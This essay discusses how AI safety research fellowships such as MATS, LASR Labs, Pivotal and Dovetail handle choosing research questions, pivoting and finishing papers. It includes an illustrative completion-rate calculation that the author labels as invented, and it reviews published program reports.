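Some programs exist mainly to produce research. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, puts fellows in teams of three or four and expects every team to write a paper. AI Safety Camp told potential funders that it was "primarily a learning-by-doing training program". A camp participant who drops two questions and learns why they were bad has gained much of what the program offers, while a LASR team that does the same may have nothing to submit. The two aims overlap, since a finished paper also shows employers what a newcomer can do.

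How soon a fellow can discover that a question is bad depends largely on the subject. The imagined fellow with the lie-detecting probe could learn in an afternoon that the model won't lie to customers. Someone looking for a mathematical definition of agency may work for months before they see any sign that they are on the wrong track.

Switching research questions can take a few days or several weeks, and larger teams lose more working hours. When four full-time people lose a week, the project loses 160 hours.

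### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A program lasts 12 weeks, and a project with a sound question takes eight. Each question a fellow might choose has a 40% chance of being sound, and nobody can finish a project with an unsound question.

If a flaw shows only at week six, about when MATS fellows traditionally submit their research plans, the fellow has six weeks left. That is too little time for another project, so 40% of fellows finish. The same share finish if the flaw shows earlier but fellows are not allowed to switch projects.

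If the flaw in an unsound question shows after two weeks and switching takes no time, a fellow can start a project at the beginning, after week two and after week four, and still have eight weeks for the last one. All three questions are unsound about 22% of the time (0.6³), so 78% of fellows finish. If each switch takes a week, the second attempt starts after week three, and a third would start after week six, which is too late. With two attempts, 64% finish (1 − 0.6²).

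A mentor might instead supply a question that is 70% likely to be sound. Then 70% of fellows finish without switching, more than with two attempts at their own questions but fewer than with three. If fellows can also switch once to a question of their own, losing a week, 82% finish (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4). This is probably the reasoning behind the advice to scope early with a mentor and keep permission to pivot. But the 82% depends on invented numbers, and a mentor whose questions were no better than the fellow's would not raise the completion rate.

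Program length matters a great deal to whether fellows finish. The table gives the share who finish when they choose their own questions and a flaw in the question becomes apparent after two weeks.

| Program length | No switching | Each switch costs a week | Switching is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 weeks | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 15 weeks | 40% | 78% | 87% |

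Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship lasted nine weeks, and the autumn round at MATS lasted ten. Pivotal's next fellowship starts on January 18 and lasts 15 weeks, according to Tobias H, who posts its announcements. With these numbers, permission to pivot doesn't increase the share of fellows who finish in nine weeks, but it nearly doubles the share who finish in 15, even when each switch takes a week.

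A fellow in a short program can also choose a smaller project. If a sound project takes four weeks instead of eight, a nine-week program leaves time for a second attempt, and 64% of fellows finish even though switching takes a week. So narrowing the question at the start also gives a fellow more time to change it later.

The calculation makes pivoting look better than it probably is, because it treats the questions as independent and the two-week test as perfect. A fellow who chose one bad question may choose the next in the same way. If half of the fellows pick sound questions 70% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, the average is still 40%, but with three attempts and no time lost to switching, 62% finish instead of 78%. Only 27% of the weaker half finish, so the fellows who most need to pivot gain less from it in absolute terms.

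If the test catches only half of the unsound questions, fellows with the other half continue until it is too late to switch, and 56% finish even if switching takes no time. If the test also rejected some sound questions, the figure would be lower. Fellows may choose better questions after each failure, as Garrett and colleagues felt they had. That would raise the figure, but the calculation leaves it out.

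### Five weeks of exploration

Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has candidates explore for five weeks before the full program, and his fellows publish a lot. For the stream that began in September 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and sent him a write-up. He accepted about 32 of them, who spent the first three weeks part-time, reading papers, going to talks and trying projects that took several days. In the last two weeks they worked full-time, in pairs, on a research sprint.

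Nanda chose about eight people, largely based on their sprints, for a 12-week research phase that began in January 2026. In this phase, each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week. He reports that almost all the fellows in his recent rounds have published at least one conference paper as joint first author. Many take an extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper.

The publication record of the eight who advance may reflect selection and mentorship rather than the exploration. These fellows have shown that they can find a question and make progress on it in two weeks, and such people would probably publish more than the average fellow in any program. If ten of the 32 would have published whatever the format, and the sprint picked out eight of those ten, then every fellow in the research phase would publish even if the five weeks had taught them nothing. The eight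 also get a very experienced mentor.

The fellows Nanda turns down after the sprint are a partial comparison group. In an earlier round, he helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprint projects, so some evidently found a publishable question during the exploration without going through the research phase. But they had all passed the first selection, and he presumably helped those with the more promising sprints.

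The five weeks of exploration are also in addition to the 12 weeks, and pairs that advance then have two months to think about what they found. Their record is therefore weak evidence about whether a fellow with only 12 weeks should spend five of them exploring, as Team Shard did.

### Three months without a paper

The Dovetail fellowship had a very different result. Dovetail is a small group working on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically what agents are and how they behave. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, written by the group's leader, describes four fellows who worked on four different projects for three months. The leader accepted three of 14 applicants, and the fourth fellow came from a project the leader had run at AI Safety Camp.

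By mid-February the fellows had earned about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is about 1,000 hours of research. That is roughly 250 hours each, or half of what a MATS fellow works in 12 weeks. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two opinion posts, but no papers.

The leader's main explanation is that it takes about three months to get people up to speed. Something similar had happened at AI Safety Camp with a mostly different group. In the leader's view, comparable programs produce papers mainly when a project centers on an experiment. A team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and analyze the results within three months, and often has a coherent paper even if the results are unexpected. Agent foundations projects seldom offer experiments like this.

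The leader also took some of the blame, having produced no result in three years of research, and acknowledged that other people had done similar work in three months. The fellows had also spent time writing explanations when they could have worked on new results. The leader had encouraged this because writing an explanation shows fellows what they don't understand.

The fellows' freedom to choose also had drawbacks. The leader had leaned toward letting people do the projects that interested them most, and the four projects ended up with little in common. The fellows collaborated less, and the leader was less useful to each of them because they couldn't follow the technical details of all four projects. In hindsight, the leader thought some of the fellows would have been equally happy with a different project that let them work together. A MATS or SPAR mentor with several fellows and a few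 hours a week could easily have the same problem.

If newcomers need three months to understand a field, a better plan in week one or a well-timed pivot might still not produce a result by week 12. The leader extended the fellowship by four months and expected the extra time to make results much more likely. This was one small group whose leader admitted being inexperienced, so it would be unfair to judge all theoretical fellowships by it. But it suggests that the eight weeks in the calculation are too short for some subjects.

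### What counts as finished

Dovetail's leader suspected that some people could have turned the group's material into papers, but thought most of those papers would have wasted readers' time. Measuring success by the number of papers would have favored a leader who was willing to publish them anyway.

Nearly every MATS project could count as finished at the end of the main program if a poster were enough, but fellows can make posters about projects that are far from complete. The summer 2025 round had 98 fellows and 57 mentors and ended with a symposium on August 22. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, the symposium included ten spotlight talks and a poster session that covered all the fellows' projects. Audiences may also rate presentations highly when the work is unfinished. MATS reported that the median presentation in winter 2023-24 scored 86 out of 100 in crowdsourced ratings, although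 most of those fellows still had a paper to write.

MATS expected fellows to finish those papers during the four-month extension in 2024 (April 1 to July 25). Almost all the fellows who took part wanted to continue because they had only just built momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only part of MATS where they produce work that outsiders can assess.

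All 36 fellows in that extension worked full-time, and nobody left early. About 75% published their research in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear. In one place, MATS gave it as 57% of the fellows who published, which would be about 43% of the whole group. In another, MATS gave it as 57% of the whole group.

Only 18 of the 36 fellows answered the follow-up survey five months later. If the 75% comes from those 18, and the other 18 published nothing, the true share would be about 38%. The fellows were also a selected group, since they needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding to get in. Even so, they were evenly divided among those whose output fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

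A fellow who can count on a six-month extension takes less risk by spending the first month looking for a question. Most fellows who apply for an extension get one. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of applicants, and Pivotal Research, which offers up to six months, accepted about 90% in its previous round. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of recent fellows continued on a funded extension.

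But the extra time doesn't fix a badly scoped project. MATS found that some new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

LASR Labs expects a result sooner. In the first week, fellows learn about and critique a handful of projects, then submit their preferences, and LASR matches them into teams. The teams have the remaining 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The paper can be a conference paper, a workshop paper or a preprint, which doesn't need peer review. Some papers meet a much higher standard. LASR Labs says NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 round.

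That is an impressive result for a program that allows one week to choose a project. But a team of four has four times as many hours as a single MATS fellow, and LASR looks for people with experience in machine learning engineering. The organizers also warn that it often takes many years to understand which projects are promising, and they limit the choice to a short list.

Other programs have looser standards. SPAR tells applicants that publications come from fellows and mentors who continue together after Demo Day. AI Safety Camp counted papers, community resources, grants for further research and moves into full-time AI safety work among the results of its January to April 2025 round. In an alumni survey, MATS found that 68% had published alignment research during or after the program. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often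 share early work. Some may have published on an entirely different question from the one they studied at MATS.

### Dropouts and changes of question

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, is unusual in having published dropout figures. In August 2025 it ran a volunteer summer program with no budget, on subjects including interpretability and AI safety. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants, or 70%, were still active at the end.

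If the projects were about the same size, the two that stopped had about 24 members together, so at least 19 of the 43 people who left must have been on projects that continued. Stopping a project therefore can't explain all of the losses, and unpaid volunteers have many other reasons to leave. At least four projects led to workshop papers, and participants often kept working for months after the program to write them. EleutherAI didn't say why the two projects stopped early. Their leaders may have sensibly abandoned a bad question, or they may have run out of time.

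The ERA Fellowship's public record is a list of people and projects. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes Chris Leong, whose project was "The Case for Wise AI Advisors". Leong had already led an AI Safety Camp project on the subject and was continuing that research. A fellow like this would settle the research question early and probably finish, but mostly because of the earlier work.

Differences in fellows' experience can also skew comparisons. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, had more senior fellows in 2024 than before and credited them with more sophisticated and complete research. Senior people probably also scope their projects faster, so simply comparing fellows who scoped early with those who scoped late would make early scoping look more effective than it is.

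None of these reports and announcements relates finishing to early scoping or to permission to pivot. Pivotal could have compared projects from before and after it changed its admissions in 2025. It had previously selected fellows and then matched them with mentors, but applicants now apply to particular mentors. When Pivotal announced the change, it predicted that this would ensure that projects were "well-scoped from the start". In 2026 it reported that fellows rated the program's quality 8.8 out of 10, and added that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

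MATS has more of the necessary data. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* combined fellows' applications with a record of their later publications, with 584 entries from five rounds. The analyst expected applications to predict publication only weakly, since the mentor, the project and later opportunities also matter. MATS also has the reviews of fellows' research plans, so it could check whether those with a well-defined project halfway through the program published more often. To learn anything about pivots, it would also have to ask fellows whether they published on the question in their plan.
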